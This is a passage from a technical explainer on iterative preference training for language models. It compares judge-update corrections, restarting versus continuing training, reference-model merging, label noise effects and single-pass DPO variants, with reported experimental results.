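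Their correction adds a term for this effect to the reward. In its simplest practical form, the reward becomes

$$r_t(x,y) + \gamma\,\big(r_t(x,y) - r_{t-1}(x,y)\big)$$

where $r_{t-1}$ and $r_t$ are the judge's scores before and after its latest update, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose the padded answer C in the bread example scored 1.0 before the update and 0.7 after it. With $\gamma = 1$, its reward is 0.4. The drop suggests that the judge had been overrating C, so the correction lowers the reward further.

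Gauthier and colleagues tested a version of the correction for preference pairs on a language model with 1 billion parameters, using a similar model as the source of true preferences. After 500 steps, the corrected model won 242 comparisons against the ordinary one, lost 201 and tied 374. When the correction used the true preferences directly, which a real team would not have, the corrected model won 440, lost 256 and tied 121. Only the final models were compared, so the results don't show whether the ordinary model had got worse during training or had just improved less.

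The clearest decline came from a simulation with a small neural network as the judge. It trained on only the latest 50 examples, with five new ones arriving at each step, so it soon lost its older evidence. This may explain why retraining did harm there but helped in the experiments of Wolf and Kirk, where the best judges kept all earlier comparisons. A larger judge also made the ordinary loop work much better. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) also found that a judge became slightly worse when it trained only on comparisons between successive versions of the language model.

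A team can check for this problem by testing each new judge on a fixed set of trusted comparisons. If accuracy falls, returning to the previous judge and collecting different data is probably better than training the language model for another round.

### Restarting the model

Wolf and Kirk also compared starting each round of language-model training from the initial model, from the latest model, and from a blend of the previous round's weights before and after training. Starting from the initial model was the most reliable.

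Models that overoptimised were hard to recover. When training continued from the latest model, it overoptimised again in round two, and the average gold score did not rise above zero in rounds three and four. Models that restarted improved in every round, with comparisons sampled the same way. Wolf and Kirk write that the final round did best for all methods, but the runs that continued from the latest model are evidently an exception. Blending steadily improved the average score but could not recover the worst seeds.

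They attribute the failure to recover partly to a loss of variety in the model's answers. A better judge can only reward good answers that the model still writes, and after long training against a flawed judge it may hardly write any. Stopping early within a round therefore matters more when the next round continues from the same weights, because overtraining can spoil the rest of the run. With a restart, the same mistake wastes one round of computation, and the comparisons it yields can improve the next judge.

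Restarting reduces the harm from missing the peak but also discards useful progress. Dong and colleagues lost no quality by continuing from the latest model, but their rounds were short, so the model may never have gone far enough to need a restart.

*RLoop* (2025) proposes a modified training loop for reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. In ordinary training, the reward kept rising for more than 700 steps, but performance on unfamiliar problems levelled off or fell from about step 140. RLoop therefore collects solutions from many points in a run and uses them to build a consolidated model as the starting point for the next run. This keeps some of the progress, but a team still has to decide how long each run should last.

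### When restarting stops a trait from growing

In each DPO cycle, *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* always marked the latest model's answers as preferred over the initial model's, without using a judge. This imitated users who prefer whichever version is newest. The first cycle used 100 pairs to introduce a trait such as superstitious optimism, and later cycles mostly used 40 to 160.

When each cycle continued from the previous cycle's model, an emotional, mystical style became much stronger, misanthropy grew moderately, and the tendency to give harmful advice hardly changed. In one example, the average sentence length had collapsed by the fourth cycle, although coherence, as rated by a language model, fell only slightly. Measuring sentence length would have revealed this change, which a stopping rule based on coherence would probably have missed.

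Restarting prevented nearly all of this growth, although the DPO loss does not guarantee that it will. Let $\pi_0$ be the initial model and $\pi_{j-1}$ the latest one. If a cycle restarts from $\pi_0$ and reaches the exact optimum, the new model satisfies

$$\log\frac{\pi_j(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\log\frac{\pi_{j-1}(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

where $c(x)$ depends only on the prompt. Suppose one cycle doubles the odds of a superstitious answer relative to an ordinary one. At $\beta = 0.1$, the next cycle would raise those odds to $2^{10}$, or 1,024, times their original value, even after a restart.

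Real cycles stop far short of this optimum. Each one made a single pass over a small data set, and restarting limited the model's total movement to what one cycle could cover. Consistent with this explanation, the trait grew despite restarts only when the learning rate was constant and the data set was larger, and then only until the second cycle. Restarting is therefore less safe when cycles are longer.

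*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* recommends limiting how many DPO cycles build on one another, but gives no number. The right limit would depend on the data, the penalty weight and the learning rate, and the experiments measured each trait with only 12 prompts. A team could instead measure the traits it cares about after each cycle and restart when any of them crosses a preset threshold.

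### Merging earlier models

The method in *TPMM-DPO* is meant to limit the errors that pass from round to round through the reference model. Instead of using only the latest model as the reference, it merges the weights $\theta^{(t)}$ of all the models so far:

$$\theta_{\mathrm{ref}} = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \alpha_t\,\theta^{(t)}, \qquad \alpha_t \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{t=0}^{T}\alpha_t = 1$$

The method learns the shares $\alpha_t$ from preference pairs while keeping the old models fixed. An extra loss term discourages giving all the weight to one model.

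The main experiment ran three rounds on Llama-3.2-3B. The reward model UltraRM-13B ranked the new answers, and the team then flipped 10% of the labels at random. Under plain iterative DPO, the length-controlled win rate fell from 28.7% to 23.4% in round three. With a merged reference, the win rate kept rising, to 31.6% when all models had equal shares in the merge and 38.8% when the shares were learned.

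The team also varied the proportion of flipped labels. This table shows how often each model's answers beat those of the supervised starting model. The first round is the same for both methods because there is nothing to merge yet.

| Labels flipped | Round 1, both | Round 2, plain | Round 3, plain | Round 2, merged | Round 3, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.2 | 62.0 | 63.9 | 66.1 | 70.8 |
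| 10% | 56.8 | 61.5 | 59.7 | 62.9 | 68.4 |
| 30% | 53.0 | 55.4 | 53.2 | 57.4 | 58.9 |
| 50% | 50.6 | 50.1 | 49.0 | 51.3 | 50.1 |
| 70% | 49.2 | 46.7 | 42.8 | 48.5 | 46.4 |

The first row is good evidence that a faulty loop can cause the decline. Without flipped labels, plain iterative DPO improved for all three rounds, so three rounds were not inherently too many. With 10% of labels flipped, the dip in this table is less than one standard error on 1,000 test prompts, but on prompts from a different data set the win rate fell from 57.4% to 51.1%, nearly three standard errors.

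The paper calls this decline over-optimisation, but UltraRM's scores for the model's responses to test prompts also fell, from 0.621 to 0.589, almost back to the starting model's 0.582. If the model had been exploiting UltraRM's errors, those scores should have risen. It seems more likely that the model had learned from the flipped labels.

Training with merging still needs good labels. When 50% of the labels are flipped, they contain no information, and neither method improves the model. At 70%, most labels favour the worse answer, so a model that learns from them should get worse, and merging only slows the decline. Merging also helped when no labels were flipped, so protection from flipped labels can't be its only benefit.

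The size of the gain is uncertain for other reasons too. UltraRM supplied both the labels and one of the scores, although the win rates came from a different judge, GPT-4.1-nano. Win rates also ranged from 63.0% to 68.4% depending on how strongly the loss spread the weight across models, and the team appears to have chosen the best setting on the test prompts. A simpler method called rDPO, which corrects the loss for the rate of flipped labels, reached 65.9%, only about 1.2 standard errors below the merged version.

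With up to 30% of labels flipped, merging removed the decline within three rounds, but only a longer run could show whether it had just delayed the peak. Teams that use merging should therefore still save and test the model from every round.

In this method, only the reference model is a blend, and the final model is the one that DPO trained. Other methods merge the trained model with its starting point, which can undo what it has learned. *Online Merging Optimizers for Boosting Rewards and Mitigating Tax in Alignment* (2024) does this merging at each training step to preserve earlier abilities. *CFA* (2026) tested the simpler approach of blending the two models after training, on a navigation task with images. The blended models scored more than 15 points below the paper's own method, which reached 86.95%. Such blending may reduce the harm from training too long, but the team must choose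 how much of the new ability to give up.

### How much iteration is needed

When to stop would matter much less if one pass of training could match several rounds. In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) argue that iterative DPO's advantage comes partly from its separate judge, not only from new answers. Replacing that judge with the scores implied by a DPO model lowered iterative DPO's average win rate after three rounds from 72.7% to 66.8%.

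They also trained a DPO model and a reward model on pairs with random labels, starting both from the same language model. After three passes, DPO's training loss was close to zero, but its loss on correctly labelled new pairs had risen well above that of random guessing, which is overfitting in the strict sense. The reward model's loss stayed near that of random guessing on both sets, so in this test it was much less prone to memorising wrong labels.

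Their method, DP3O, first trains a reward model on the original pairs. It then runs DPO once on the same pairs, using the reward model's estimated preference probability $\hat p$ to soften each label. The target probability for the winning answer is

$$\alpha + (1-\alpha)\,\hat p$$

where $\alpha$ is the weight given to the original label. If $\hat p = 0.8$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the target is 0.9. At $\beta = 0.1$, the loss is then lowest when the gap between the two answers is 22 nats, whereas with ordinary labels it has no lowest point. The softer target removes one reason for DPO to keep pushing the answers apart, though not the need to check their quality.

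Zhang and colleagues compared the methods on a 2.8-billion-parameter model and used a 7-billion-parameter gold model to score the results. Each round of iterative DPO used a different third of the prompts.

| Training | Win rate against the starting model | Win rate against preferred answers in the data | Training time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, one pass | 78.6% | 47.9% | 0.92 |
| DP3O, one pass | 82.7% | 53.2% | 1.55 |
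| Iterative DPO, round 1 | 53.0% | 29.5% | not reported |
| Iterative DPO, round 2 | 78.0% | 45.7% | not reported |
| Iterative DPO, round 3 | 84.3% | 61.1% | 2.67 for all rounds |

DP3O took 42% less time than three rounds of iterative DPO. The paper calls their performance comparable, which is fair when both are judged against the starting model. But against the preferred answers in the data, iterative DPO scored 7.9 points higher, a gap of more than five standard errors on 2,500 test prompts. One pass of DP3O did better than two rounds of iterative DPO but worse than three. Using softened labels in all three rounds raised the average win rate from 72.7% to 74.3%, so they can also help within a loop.

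Bad labels can reverse this comparison. With 30% of the original labels flipped, iterative DPO still improved every round, but its average win rate reached only 54.4%, compared with 59.6% for DP3O. With 45% flipped, the starting model remained the best in the run, and iterative DPO won only 24.4% of comparisons with it after round one, 18.7% after round two and 16.8% after round three.

This is much worse than the result in *TPMM-DPO*, where flipping half the labels left the win rate near 50%. The difference probably comes from how the errors arose. In *TPMM-DPO*, each flip was independent, so the errors partly cancelled out. Zhang and colleagues flipped labels before training the judge, and a judge that has learned the wrong preferences makes similar mistakes on many answers. Picking the judge's highest- and lowest-scoring answers from eight then amplifies those mistakes.

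It therefore makes sense to start with one pass and softened labels, then try a round with new answers and keep the result only if it improves an outside measure. Even one pass can cause forgetting. Mistral-7B's accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics test fell from 28.1% before preference training to 21.8% with DPO and 23.5% with DP3O.
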